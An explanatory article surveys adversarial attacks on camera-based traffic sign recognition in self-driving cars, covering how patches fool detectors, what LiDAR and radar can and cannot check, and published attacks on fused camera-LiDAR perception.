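# Adversarial attacks on camera-based traffic sign recognition in autonomous vehicles

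## How a car reads a traffic sign

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) finds traffic signs in a car's camera images and determines what each one means. An adversarial attack on TSR is a deliberate change to a sign, or to the light or scene around it, that makes the software give a wrong answer. To a passer-by, the sign may just look dirty or vandalised. Researchers have published such attacks since at least 2017, and their results differ sharply on how serious the danger is. Some researchers tested a neural network on its own, while others tested a production car or a simulated one.

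Most of the research concerns regulatory signs, such as stop, yield, no entry and speed limit signs, which impose a legal duty or ban. Warning signs mark hazards such as bends, and direction signs point to places. Regulatory signs have fairly regular designs; a red octagon, for example, means only "stop". The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals standardises signs across some 52 countries, and the United States has its own federal manual. This regularity helped early systems considerably. The first production cars with sign recognition, in 2008 and 2009, read only Europe's round speed limit signs.

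A car can brake for a parked lorry without knowing any traffic law, but it can't tell from the shape of a road whether the limit is 25 or 40 mph, or which of two crossing streets has to give way. Speed limit signs with different numbers differ only in their print. Many cars carry maps that can store these rules, but the maps lag behind when road crews put up temporary signs or replace permanent ones. In *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a chapter of the Model S owner's manual, Tesla warns that even its newest map data lacks some traffic lights and stop signs. Sometimes the print is not enough either, because a "50" means miles per hour in Northern Ireland and kilometres per hour just across the border in the Republic.

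### One stop sign, from the lens to the brakes

*SoK*, a review of attacks on the sensors of autonomous vehicles (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), divides the car's software into modules that run in a fixed order. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Planning uses that description to choose a path and a speed, and control issues the steering, acceleration and braking commands. Each module treats the previous one's output as correct, so a mistake in reading a stop sign can affect whether the car brakes.

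The first step is a camera behind the windscreen, which records a flat picture many times a second. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, treat 20 pictures a second as a common rate and measure attacks over the last 30 metres before the sign. At 25 mph, a car covers that distance in about 2.7 seconds and takes a little over 50 pictures of our stop sign. The sign first appears as a small reddish blob, then grows larger and sharper as it drifts towards the edge of the frame.

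Each picture goes into an object detector, a neural network trained on many labelled images. It outputs a list of entries, each with a rectangle marking a place in the picture, a class label and a confidence score. For a stop sign, the entry might be a rectangle around the octagon, the label "stop sign" and a score of 0.93. The software then drops entries that score below some threshold. A detector can only output the classes in its training data. COCO, a public image collection used to train many detectors, has a class for stop signs but none for speed limits. Wang and colleagues could therefore use ready-made COCO models for their stop sign tests, but for a 25 mph sign they had to train their own on ARTS, a collection of American traffic signs.

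Detectors come in two main types. A one-stage detector such as YOLO predicts rectangles and labels for the whole picture in a single pass, and engineers value it for its speed. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that probably contain an object and then classifies each one separately, which takes longer but has a reputation for accuracy. Both do the same job on our stop sign, but they can fail on different inputs, and an attacker usually doesn't know which type a given car uses.

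A single picture is unreliable because a van may cover the sign for half a second or glare may wash it out. Most systems therefore link detections from successive pictures into one object, a step called tracking, and keep that object in memory through short gaps, typically for no more than about three seconds. Some production cars keep a sign in memory for much longer, until the car has passed the sign's position, a design called spatial memorisation.

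The car may then combine the camera's output with other information. A map may list a stop sign at this corner, and the car uses GPS to determine which corner it has reached. The car may also carry LiDAR and radar. A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light that reaches it from each direction. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance, speed and direction of whatever reflects them. Sensor fusion combines these outputs into one estimate. In early fusion, as Khan and colleagues describe it, the software merges raw or nearly raw data before it looks for objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches up their results, for instance by checking whether a LiDAR box and a camera box overlap. For a stop sign, the other sensors can mostly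 confirm that something is there, while the car reads the word on it through the camera.

In the last step, the system sends the recognized sign to a dashboard display or a motion planner. When it should do so depends on the sign. A stop sign is useful only before the car reaches it. A new speed limit takes effect at the sign, and in the production cars that Wang and colleagues drove, the display showed the new limit only when the car was halfway past it.

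### Who acts on the reading

The same reading can have very different consequences, depending on what the car does with it and whether a human driver stands in between.

In the mildest case, the car shows the sign and leaves the driver to respond. *Road signs and speeding response*, a page in the Swedish car maker Polestar's manual, describes functions that show the current limit in the driver display and warn the driver with light and sound when the car exceeds it. A wrong limit does harm here only if the driver believes it. The same page also describes an automatic speed limiter, which weakens the accelerator pedal's response when the car is over the limit. European law calls such functions intelligent speed assistance (ISA). They determine the speed limit from a camera, a map or both, and warn the driver or limit the speed.

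According to the *Speed Assist* chapter of Tesla's Model 3 manual, the car's touchscreen shows the speed limit, and a driver using cruise control can tap the displayed sign to make that limit the new cruising speed. The driver decides whether to adopt the limit, and the car then holds that speed. The screen may show no limit when the car cannot determine one or has determined one with low confidence.

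Some systems also brake for signs under the driver's supervision. Tesla's stop sign function, which the company labels a beta feature, works only while the driver is using cruise control or Autosteer, the lane-keeping function. As the car approaches a stop sign, it shows a red line on the instrument display to mark its planned stopping point. It then stops there and waits for the driver to press the accelerator. Pressing it before the car has stopped has no effect. If no red line appears, the car will not slow down, so an attentive driver can see that it has missed the sign, but has only a few seconds to react. Tesla holds the driver responsible for stopping throughout. It also warns of two errors, both of which can happen without an attack: the car may ignore a junction that the camera cannot see, or wrongly detect a stop sign and slow down.

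A robotaxi has no driver to notice a missing red line, so a misread sign has to be caught by the car's own systems or with the company's map.

### What makers disclose about their sources

Car makers do not publish their recognition software, and Wang and colleagues know of no general method for reconstructing it from the outside. Public knowledge of it comes from manuals, company announcements and regulations.

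The broadest count, in the same paper, is a survey of the official websites and vehicle manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023. It found direct evidence of a windscreen camera for TSR for at least 13 brands, but not for Chevrolet or Subaru. Those 13 brands accounted for about 10.7 million of the roughly 15.6 million vehicles sold in the country that year, although a brand that offers the function does not necessarily fit it to every car. For 12 of the 13, the makers mentioned only the camera, and the survey found no evidence of a second source such as a map.

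That last finding deserves some caution. Makers write manuals for drivers and have little reason to explain in them how the software weighs one input against another, so some of the 12 may well use a map without mentioning it. Still, the finding is the best public indication that a large share of cars sold in the United States may read signs with one camera and no cross-check.

Tesla's *About Self-Driving* describes features that use cameras on the front, rear and both sides of the car. The stop sign function relies mainly on the forward cameras but also uses GPS and map data. These additional data can introduce errors. Tesla says a wrong speed limit can result from outdated entries in the map database or from a miscalculated position, for example when the car is on a surface street but the system places it on the adjacent motorway.

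A recital in the European rules on ISA (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) allows makers to rely on cameras, map data and machine learning, but a real sign with a number on it "should always take precedence" over any other information in the vehicle. This helps at roadworks, where the map is out of date and the temporary sign is right. It also helps an attacker who can put up a convincing false sign, because a car that follows the rule will use the false limit even when its map is correct. The annex to the rules, in a text from the Council of the European Union, has a separate category for implicit signs, which show no number or a crossed-out one. For these signs, the car has to determine the limit from national law.

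Mobileye, which supplies camera systems to many car makers, advertises a shared map that supplies the speed limit when a branch hides the sign or weather has worn it down. The company builds the map from road data collected by cars that use its technology. The claim is Mobileye's own, and it concerns signs that the camera cannot see, which are an easier problem than signs that the camera sees but misreads.

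The robotaxi operator Waymo has described fairly clearly how its cars use cameras and maps to interpret road signs. In its sixth-generation system, cameras with 17-megapixel sensors read the signs, and lidar and radar support perception when the cameras' view is poor (Waymo, 2026). Before starting service in a new area, Waymo maps the streets in detail, including stop signs, but its cars also respond to temporary stop signs they encounter. The car can therefore get information about a permanent stop sign from both the map and its sensors, but presumably relies on its sensors alone for a temporary one until somebody updates the map. The map also stores speed limits and shows when vehicles on a crossing street have a stop sign, which a camera could not easily detect because the sign faces another way (Waymo, 2020). Waymo does not explain in these accounts which source prevails when the map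 and the cameras disagree about a sign.

### What an attacker tries to achieve

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a neural network get it wrong, usually while people still recognise it easily. On the road, the alteration has to be physical. The most common form is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to cause one chosen error. The attacker computes the pattern by repeatedly adjusting it in response to a detector's output. The patch may be a sticker on part of a real sign or a poster the size of a whole sign.

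Attackers can try to cause three kinds of error. A hiding attack makes the recogniser miss a real sign. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can keep the detector from finding it, and the car may drive on. An appearing attack makes the recogniser detect a sign that is not there, as when it labels a poster on a fence "stop sign" and the car brakes in moving traffic. An altering attack, which many papers call misclassification, makes the recogniser mistake one sign for another, such as reading a 25 mph sign as 45 mph. Wang and colleagues note that security researchers have studied altering attacks less than the other two, possibly because the consequences are less direct, although they look direct for a car that sets its own speed from the sign.

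The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's structure and all its learned numbers, and can calculate how each change in the print would shift the output. Researchers can do this with a model they have downloaded. A production car's software is closed, so the realistic option is a black-box transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the patch on an available model, called the surrogate, prints it, and hopes that the unknown model in the car makes the same mistake. This may work because networks that learned the same task from similar pictures often share weaknesses, but it is not guaranteed. To improve the odds, Wang and colleagues computed their patches on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, one from each family of detectors.

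Published success rates also depend on what the researchers count. The model-level success rate is the share of camera frames in which the recogniser makes the error the attacker wants. System-level success is judged by what the whole car displays or does. If a patch hides our stop sign from the recogniser in 25 of the 50 frames the car captures as it approaches, the model-level success rate is 50%. But the recogniser still detects the sign in the other 25 frames, and a few consecutive detections may be enough to make the car stop.

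## What LiDAR and radar can tell about a sign

A patch that makes the recogniser miss a stop sign doesn't remove the metal plate. A car with LiDAR or radar still receives reflections from that plate, so it may have evidence that the attacker hasn't altered. The literature tends to cover this only briefly. *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists sign reading among the camera's tasks. *Could microscale concave interfaces help self-driving cars read road signs?*, a Physics World article about a new sign material, says that car LiDAR cannot recognise traffic signs.

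The LiDAR and radar in cars now on the road probably can't read signs, but physics doesn't rule it out. For attacks, it also matters whether a sensor that can't read a sign can still expose a false reading by the camera.

### What comes back from the sign

Car LiDAR uses near-infrared light, just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. Most units operate at a wavelength of 905 nanometres (nm) and a premium tier at 1550 nm, according to *Mirage* (2026), a paper on attacks against LiDAR object detection. For each returning pulse, the sensor records a distance and an intensity, which is the amount of light that came back.

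The distances that LiDAR measures contain almost no information about what is printed on a sign. *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017) measured a flat target about 2.4 metres away in eight colours. The average distances for seven of the colours were within 4 mm of one another, and black appeared about 2 cm nearer. So in a plot of distances, a stop sign is a blank octagon, and a 25 mph sign looks the same as a 45 mph sign.

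The intensity of the LiDAR return is more promising. A thin plastic film called retroreflective sheeting covers the face of nearly every road sign in the United States. The Federal Highway Administration defines retroreflection as reflection that redirects incoming light back towards its source, which is why a sign shines in a driver's headlights at night. A LiDAR unit's laser and detector are close together, so it is well placed to catch this light. *Coherent lidar for ride-hailing autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a 1550 nm instrument in which the outgoing and returning light share the same optics. For such an instrument, the relevant measure of a surface is how much light it sends back along the exact line of arrival, compared with an ideal matte surface. Retroreflective sheeting is designed to score very high on this measure.

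A sign's radar echo comes from its metal plate. Car radars transmit at around 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 4 mm. The ink is perhaps a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, around one per cent of the wavelength, and the plate behind it reflects nearly all of the wave whatever is printed on it. Two signs with different numbers therefore return practically the same echo. The plate's angle affects the echo much more, because flat aluminium acts as a mirror at this wavelength. A sign that squarely faces the car returns a strong echo, while one turned a few degrees away may reflect most of the energy past the car.

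### How many points land on a letter

An American stop sign 0.75 metres wide spans 0.86 degrees of the view from a car 50 metres away. The Seyond Robin E1X, a current car LiDAR covered in TechInsights' *Summary* (2026), measures a point every 0.1 degrees horizontally and every 0.2 degrees vertically, so about nine points land across the sign's width. The letters are 25 cm high, or 0.29 degrees, so only one or two points fall over the height of each letter, which is too few to read "STOP".

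A camera captures the letter in more detail at the same distance. An 8-megapixel camera that spreads 3,840 pixels evenly over a 120-degree view has 32 pixels per degree, so the letter is about nine pixels high. A narrower lens, or the 17-megapixel sensors that Waymo uses, would put more pixels on the letter.

The smallest angle at which a radar can separate two objects is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. An antenna 22 cm wide resolves about 1 degree, or 87 cm at 50 metres, which is wider than the whole sign. To match the LiDAR's 0.1 degrees, the antenna would have to be over 2 metres wide, wider than most cars. Valeo (2025), a French supplier of car sensors, ranks radar below both LiDAR and cameras for resolution and says it struggles to separate objects. A sign's echo may merge with that of its pole or a nearby guardrail. Khan and colleagues note that some newer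 radars also measure height. This could help to distinguish a raised panel from a parked car, but it does not reveal the lettering.

The same arithmetic for shorter distances gives these figures:

| Distance to the sign | LiDAR points across the sign (0.1° apart) | LiDAR rows over one letter (0.2° apart) | Camera pixels over one letter (32 per degree) | Radar cells across the sign (1° each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
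| 50 m | 9 | 1–2 | 9 | 1 |
| 20 m | 21 | 3–4 | 23 | 2 |
| 10 m | 43 | 7 | 46 | 4 |

Old dot-matrix displays formed readable capitals from seven rows of dots, so seven rows is a reasonable guess at the minimum. The Seyond reaches seven rows about 10 metres from the sign. A car at 25 mph covers that distance in 0.9 seconds and would need an emergency stop, braking at over 6 metres per second squared, to stop within it.

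Too few points was a good reason to rule out reading by LiDAR when a unit had 16 or 64 lines, but this objection is quickly getting weaker and is a poor one for the densest sensors now coming to market. Caixin Global's *RoboSense Unveils More Accurate Lidar* (2026) reports that the Chinese maker RoboSense presented a car LiDAR with 2,160 lines and 4 million pixels in April 2026. The article puts Huawei's product at 896 lines and Hesai's at more than 1,000. The cost of a line has fallen from 10,000 yuan to 10. If a sensor had 2,160 lines across the Seyond's 20-degree vertical view, about 30 of them would cross a 25 cm letter at 50 metres. The real field of view may well be taller, which would put fewer lines on the letter. But even 1,080 lines, the upper figure that TechInsights' *RoboSense EM4/E1 vs. Sony Automotive LiDAR Sensors* (2026) gives for another RoboSense model, would put 15 lines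 on the letter under the same assumption.

### Whether the print shows up in infrared

A dense grid of points is useful only if the ink and its background return different amounts of infrared light. According to the Manual of Traffic Signs, a reference website, a sign gets its colour from pigments in or on the sheeting, or from a translucent coloured film on top. Sign makers choose these for their appearance in visible light. A red film has to absorb green and blue but may let nearly all infrared through, in which case the white letters of "STOP" and the red field around them would return about equally strong signals. The black numerals on a white speed limit sign are more likely to show up if the black contains carbon, which also absorbs infrared.

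These expectations come from general optics and could be wrong for particular products. Contrast measurements for standard sign inks at 905 and 1550 nm would settle the matter, but they are hard to find in the open literature. Road engineers' use of LiDAR to check whether sheeting has worn out offers a hint. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (Zhang, Owor and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers used camera images to work out which sign colour each LiDAR point had landed on. They may have needed the colour because it affects the LiDAR intensity, or only because American rules set different minimum values for different colours.

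Sheeting can also be too bright for the sensor. In *Lidar for Maintenance of Pavement Reflective Markings and Retroreflective Signs*, Olsen, Parrish and colleagues (2018) scanned signs for Oregon's transport department with a survey-grade LiDAR on a truck. They hoped to measure how well the sheeting worked, but concluded that they couldn't do so reliably because the returns saturated the sensor, reaching the top of its intensity scale. When the letters and the background both reach that maximum, there is no contrast between them. *Mirage* points out that signs also appear as saturated regions in KITTI, a widely used driving dataset.

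Saturation depends on the hardware, though. Olsen and colleagues include an example from a different scanner that saturated less. Zhang and colleagues drove around Columbia, Missouri, with a Livox HAP LiDAR, estimated the reflective quality of 462 signs, and flagged 68 for immediate replacement. They could hardly have ranked the signs if every return had been saturated.

The dense new sensors have a similar problem. RoboSense's 2,160-line unit uses single-photon detectors, which respond to individual particles of light and then switch off briefly to reset. For the laboratory sensor in *VisionSIM* (2026), this pause lasts about 11 nanoseconds. When a strong return arrives from a stop sign, the first photons switch the detector off and the later ones go uncounted. This effect, called pile-up, makes the measured intensity too low and the distance slightly too short. Brighter surfaces lose a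 larger share of their photons, so pile-up reduces the contrast between light and dark areas needed to read the sign.

In *Ghosts in the Point Clouds*, Gump, Henley and colleagues (2026) reduced the laser light by a factor of 10,000 to measure a stop sign with negligible pile-up. They also studied glare, which occurs when light from a bright return scatters inside the sensor and reaches neighbouring pixels. Glare creates false points around the sign and can hide real objects. They warn that a child standing beneath a stop sign could disappear from the depth image, and that an overhead motorway sign could produce a phantom wall that makes a car brake. Older spinning LiDARs largely avoided glare by activating only one detector at a time in each optical group. SPIE, the optics society, also reports trouble with bright road signs in its tests of nine car LiDAR models.

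Software can correct some of this. A stronger return bunches the counted photons into a shorter burst, so Gump and colleagues use the burst's width to look up the true intensity. They then predict how much glare that return should cause elsewhere and discard points that this glare would explain. The method worked well indoors on a stop sign, traffic cones and a safety vest, but they have not tested it in outdoor traffic, where sunlight adds noise. The same correction might restore some contrast between ink and sheeting, but they were aiming for clean distance measurements and did not use it to read signs.

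### What researchers have done with LiDAR so far

Finding a sign with LiDAR is much easier than reading one. *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (Neel, Darwesh and colleagues, 2019) describes a small electric shuttle at Texas A&M University that found signs with quite basic equipment, a 16-beam LiDAR on its roof. The software discarded points behind the shuttle or more than 10 metres to either side, then those below a set intensity. It removed isolated points and checked that the rest lay on a flat surface facing the vehicle.

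At speeds of up to 3 metres per second, this method found signs from as far as 20 metres away, but it was reliable only from about 10 metres, where about 40 lidar points landed on the sign. The paper gives no error rate. The stop signs came out as hexagons because so few beams crossed them. Beams on this lidar model are 2 degrees apart, so at 25 metres neighbouring beams are 87 cm apart and a stop sign can fit between them. Neel and colleagues wrote that they needed a camera to classify the signs. Texas A&M University adds on a project page that the intensity drops with distance for most signs, which suggests that any fixed brightness threshold will suit some ranges better than others.

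The shuttle's limits come partly from an old sensor, but the way it divides the work between LiDAR and camera is typical. *Deep Learning for Image and Point Cloud Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2020), a review of the field, describes the usual design. The software locates signs in the LiDAR data by their strong reflection, then classifies the matching part of the camera image, because the LiDAR points lack the dense texture needed for classification. An adversarial patch on the sign therefore still reaches the classifier through the camera image.

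*Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?* (2021), a review, is more hopeful about LiDAR. It cites several studies with promising results for detecting signs and other traffic control devices, and argues that shadow, sunlight and darkness affect LiDAR less than they affect a camera. It also warns that the position and tilt of a sign change how much laser light comes back. This does not contradict the shuttle experiment, because LiDAR can detect a sign without identifying what it means.

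Many laser studies of signs serve road inventories. *Traffic Sign Timely Visual Recognizability Evaluation Based on 3D Measurable Point Clouds* (2017) cites several papers with "inventory" in the title, one of them about an "image-based" inventory. A road agency can process its scans later, without a time limit, but a car has only a second or two, and the sign may be at an awkward angle for most of that time.

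The most direct proposal for reading a sign by laser from a car comes from Valeo's sensor division. *Method and processor for identifying stationary traffic signs* (Renard, Nasir and Amalendra, 2026), a patent application dating from October 2023, describes software that finds a sign in the point cloud and follows it over several frames to confirm that it is stationary. The software then uses differences in intensity to extract letters or symbols from the sign's face and passes them to an image recogniser. One claim covers doing this from a moving vehicle.

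So at least one large supplier considers the idea worth patenting. But a patent application is weak evidence that a method works, because the applicant doesn't have to show how often it reads a sign correctly, at what distance or in what weather. No published road test appears to report a LiDAR that reads the words or numbers on a sign from a moving car.

### What a second sensor can expose

If a car's LiDAR can find sign panels but cannot read them, the car can still compare those detections with the camera's output. How useful the comparison is depends heavily on what the attacker is trying to do.

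When a hiding attack keeps the camera's detector from reporting a sign, LiDAR still returns a bright, flat surface at the roadside, facing the car. LiDAR may also identify a stop sign by its octagonal outline, or a yield sign by its downward-pointing triangle. However, telling an octagon from a disc takes good resolution. The corners of a 0.75-metre octagon extend only 3 cm beyond a circle of the same width, and LiDAR points 0.1 degrees apart are that close together only within about 18 metres of the sign. This difficulty matters more in Europe, where round signs are common, than in the United States.

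However, streets are full of reflective panels that don't affect how a car should drive, such as parking signs and street names. Licence plates, traffic cones and safety vests also reflect strongly. A detector with a limited list of classes will leave many of these unlabelled even without an attack, and a car that braked for every unexplained panel would be dangerous. The car could respond more gently, for instance by accepting a lower confidence score from the camera at that spot. This might recover a stop sign scored just below the detector's threshold, but would do little for one that the patch had suppressed completely.

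Appearing attacks are more vulnerable to this kind of check. A stop sign projected onto a wall or hedge has no separate panel. A paper poster on a fence has a surface, but ordinary paper returns far less laser light than sheeting. Gump and colleagues used a similar effect to get glare-free reference measurements, covering the reflective parts of their stop sign and other objects with black paper and tape. A car could therefore require a panel of roughly the right size that reflects laser light strongly before it acted on a sign.

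But some genuine signs would also fail that test. The 68 signs that Zhang and colleagues flagged make up about 15% of their sample. The share that a car would wrongly reject is probably lower, because a sign too worn for night-time standards may still look brighter than the trees behind it, but it depends on where the engineers set the threshold. Electronic speed limit signs would also fail, because they form their numbers with lamps. A fake made from the same plate and sheeting as a real sign would easily pass, as would a real sign that somebody has stolen and put up on the wrong street.

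Altering attacks are the hardest to catch because the plate, its outline and its position stay the same. A European disc with "30" on it has the same shape as one with "80". Stickers that block the sheeting underneath may show up as dark patches in the intensity data, but dirt, snow and graffiti can do the same. At best the car would learn that something covers part of the sign, which is a reason for caution but does not reveal the original number. If the attacker replaces the whole face with a false one printed on normal retroreflective sheeting, even that trace disappears. A LiDAR that could read the legend would then read the same false number in infrared that the camera reads in visible light.

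Reading the sign in infrared might help against a subtler alteration, where a person still reads "25" and only the neural network misreads the sign. The infrared image would go through a different sensor and probably a different network, so the attacker would have to find one pattern that fooled both. Nobody will know how much harder that is for traffic signs until somebody builds such a reader.

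Radar adds little to this. It can provide evidence that a metal object stands at about the right distance, and a cardboard fake would return a weaker echo than an aluminium plate. But a real sign also returns a weak echo at some angles, and if a fake is tied to a steel pole, the radar picks up the pole's echo.

Nobody seems to have measured how well a panel check would perform against sign attacks. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and identified the lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors as one of the field's main gaps. They also warn against treating agreement between sensors as proof. In a simulation, they combined an infrared laser attack with false LiDAR returns to create phantom objects that the fusion software accepted with high confidence. An attacker with that equipment could in principle fake the LiDAR returns of a panel behind a projected sign, although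 this would take far more effort than putting up a poster.

### Signs designed for a second sensor

Road authorities could change the signs instead of improving the car. Qiaoqiang Gan, an optical engineer at the University at Buffalo, and his colleagues have developed a film made of a single layer of tiny polymer spheres on the sticky side of transparent tape. Light reflects two or three times inside the spheres, and the emerging beams interfere to form rainbow-coloured rings. Under a fixed lamp, the film's visible colour changes as a camera moves past. LiDAR's light source moves with the sensor, so its infrared image stays stable. In a test described in a trade report (Butcher, 2021), the researchers coated a stop sign with the film and recorded it with a camera and LiDAR.

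The team suggests that a car that checked both signals would be less likely to misread a damaged or altered sign. This is plausible because a plain printed sticker would not reproduce the colour change. But the experiments tested the film's optics, and Gan told Physics World that the group was still looking for partners to develop and test robotic systems that could read such signs. The film would also not help the many cars that read signs with a camera alone.

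RoS, a research design from 2021, is a passive roadside surface with a pattern that a car's radar can decode. Sign makers could also put a code in the sheeting that shows up only in infrared, and a roadside transmitter could broadcast the speed limit by radio. Ordinary signs have none of these features today. If codes were introduced gradually, most genuine signs would lack one at first, so a car couldn't treat a missing code as evidence of tampering, and an attacker could put up a fake without one. A digital signature from the road authority would stop an attacker from inventing a new speed limit, but the signed message would also have to state where the sign belongs, to stop them from copying or moving a valid code to another road.

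## How sign reading compares with detecting obstacles, lanes and traffic lights

Unless a sign carries a machine-readable code, a car can read its words only through the camera. More than one kind of sensor can detect most other things a car has to perceive. A pedestrian, for example, reflects visible light to the camera, laser pulses to the LiDAR and radio waves to the radar, and also gives off heat. A printed pattern that disrupts camera-based detection has little effect on the other signals.

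The table below compares five perception tasks. A car's camera captures the same thing many times as the car approaches, so an early mistake does little harm if the system corrects it from a later image in time.

| Task | What carries the information | Sensors that receive it | Does the approach correct an early error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles and pedestrians | Shape, size and motion | Camera, LiDAR, radar, sometimes a thermal camera | Usually: the object fills more of the view and returns more laser points |
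| Distance to an object | Travel time of a pulse, or the difference between two camera views | LiDAR and radar directly, cameras by estimate | Usually, if the car has a ranging sensor and trusts it |
| Lane markings | Contrast between paint and road surface | Camera, and to some extent LiDAR | Often: new paint keeps coming into view, though the car may steer wrongly first |
| Traffic lights | Colour and position of emitted light | Camera | Partly: the car can keep watching up to the stop line |
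| Signs | Printed words, numbers and symbols | Camera | Only before the car passes the sign |

Lane markings fall somewhere in the middle. They depend on contrast, and *Why Do Some Highway Stripes Alternate Between Black And White?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that highway engineers add black borders because white paint is hard to see on sunny concrete. But lane paint usually contains glass beads that return laser light, so a LiDAR can often detect the line too. Telling paint from bare road along a stripe many metres long takes far less detail than reading a number.

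Extra sensors have their own weaknesses. Thermal cameras find people in darkness and fog, but heise online's *Study*, an article on research at the University of Florida, describes how other heat sources can make them show phantom obstacles. The important question is whether one trick can fool several sensors at once.

### What a second sensor is worth

Suppose a patch makes the camera miss an object 90% of the time, and LiDAR misses the same object 1% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both sensors miss it is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, or 0.9%. Adding LiDAR therefore cuts the attacker's success rate a hundredfold, even though the camera is just as easy to fool.

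For the words on a sign, adding LiDAR gives no gain in the same calculation. A LiDAR that cannot read them misses them 100% of the time, so the result is still 90% (0.9 × 1).

The 0.9% figure assumes that the car reacts to an object that either sensor reports. If the software requires both to agree, the car detects the object only when neither sensor fails, which happens 0.1 × 0.99 = 9.9% of the time. It then misses the object 90.1% of the time, slightly more often than with the camera alone. Requiring agreement works much better against phantom objects. If a patch makes the camera report a phantom 90% of the time and LiDAR has a false return in the same place 1% of the time, the car reacts to the phantom only 0.9% of the time. Engineers therefore have to balance missed objects against phantoms, and most systems probably compromise by weighing confidence scores.

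The figure also assumes independence. Without that assumption, the formula is:

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(LiDAR misses, given that the camera misses)

The second factor stays at 1% only if whatever fooled the camera has no effect on the LiDAR. That assumption is reasonable for a sticker, which changes an object's colours but hardly its shape. Thick fog, however, degrades both sensors without any attacker. If the second factor rises to 50%, the car misses the object 45% of the time, and most of the benefit is lost.

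### Attacks on fused sensors

An attacker can also raise that second factor on purpose. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, did so by changing an object's shape, which affects both the camera image and the laser points. They started with a digital model of a traffic cone, a bench or a child's toy car and moved points on its surface by a few centimetres, adjusting them repeatedly until the detection networks stopped detecting the object. This was a white-box attack on both sensors' networks, which came mainly from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

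They inserted each object into 100 recorded street scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car, and counted a success only when the camera network and the LiDAR network both missed it. In those cases, no rule for merging the two outputs could have detected the object. Both networks missed the cone and the bench in every scene, and the toy car in 91 to 97% of scenes, depending on the pair of networks. Random dents of about the same average size worked in only 8% of scenes, so nearly all of the attack's success came from computing the dents carefully.

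The physical tests were more modest. Cao and colleagues printed a full-size 75 cm cube and drove around it with a roof-mounted LiDAR, whose network detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. They then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested both sensors together on a model road at roughly one-seventh scale, using a phone camera and a small LiDAR. Both networks missed the printed cone at 18 of 20 positions, compared with 1 of 20 for a normal cone. Because both missed it 90% of the time, the second factor in the formula must have been at least 90%. In a driving simulator, an Apollo car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the normal one.

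So the assumption that the sensors fail independently can be almost completely wrong. But the attacker needed access to both networks or to similar ones (objects computed for one pair fooled another pair about 75% of the time). The attacker also had to leave a solid object in a traffic lane, whereas changing a speed limit reading only requires fooling the camera.

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked only the LiDAR. Their attacker fires a laser at the sensor to add up to 200 false points, without knowing anything about the car's software. When the false points formed the shape of a car in an empty part of the scene, three widely used fusion algorithms accepted it less than 5% of the time, because the camera image showed nothing there. A fourth did much worse, but nearly 40% of its detections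 were false even without an attack. Fusion therefore gave about as much protection against a crude attack on one sensor as expected from the simple arithmetic.

Hallyburton and colleagues then placed the false points to match the camera image. A single camera records an object's direction but not its distance, so a rectangle around a car in the image corresponds to a long pyramid of space, called a frustum, that widens away from the lens. False points anywhere inside this frustum are consistent with the image. In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 laser points. The researchers added 20 random points centred 7 metres behind it, and the fusion algorithm reported the car at the false position.

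In simulation, nearly 100% of target cars at 15 to 40 metres were "attackable" with all seven algorithms tested. A car counted as attackable if at least one of the many combinations of point count and distance tried on it worked, so a single attempt on the road would succeed less often. The researchers' hardware did place false points at controlled distances in the data from a real LiDAR, but they had not fully demonstrated the attack with both the laser and the target car moving.

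The frustum attack works because, in a car with one camera and one LiDAR, only the LiDAR measures distance directly, and the car cannot use the camera to check that measurement. Sign reading has a similar weakness, because only the camera can read the legend. A carmaker can improve the check on distance by adding radar or a second camera, but there is no comparable sensor to add for the legend.

Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, only seven attacked fused perception, and several of those manipulated a single sensor. Only 15 studies included real-world tests. Khan and colleagues' own simulation, which combined an infrared projection with false LiDAR returns, is also limited evidence, because they represented the projection by pasting a photograph of a pedestrian into a recorded street scene. They then added a matching cluster of laser points. The software reported a pedestrian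 with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

However, the software was PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues classify as a LiDAR-only algorithm. Unless Khan and colleagues adapted it to use images, it may have detected the pedestrian from the false laser points alone. They present one example scene and do not claim that the attack would work physically, partly because car cameras have filters that block most infrared light. The experiment doesn't establish that a camera and a LiDAR were both fooled, though a coordinated phantom remains plausible.

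### When one sensor dominates

Fusion can also fail when an attacker targets only the camera, if the software relies on it too heavily. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five published fusion models on nuScenes, a large collection of recorded drives. Two detect objects and three estimate distances. The study degraded one sensor's data at a time, using eight kinds of blur or lens distortion for the camera and three kinds of corruption for the radar. None of the camera corruptions was an adversarial patch, so the results cover degraded images but not inputs computed to fool the models.

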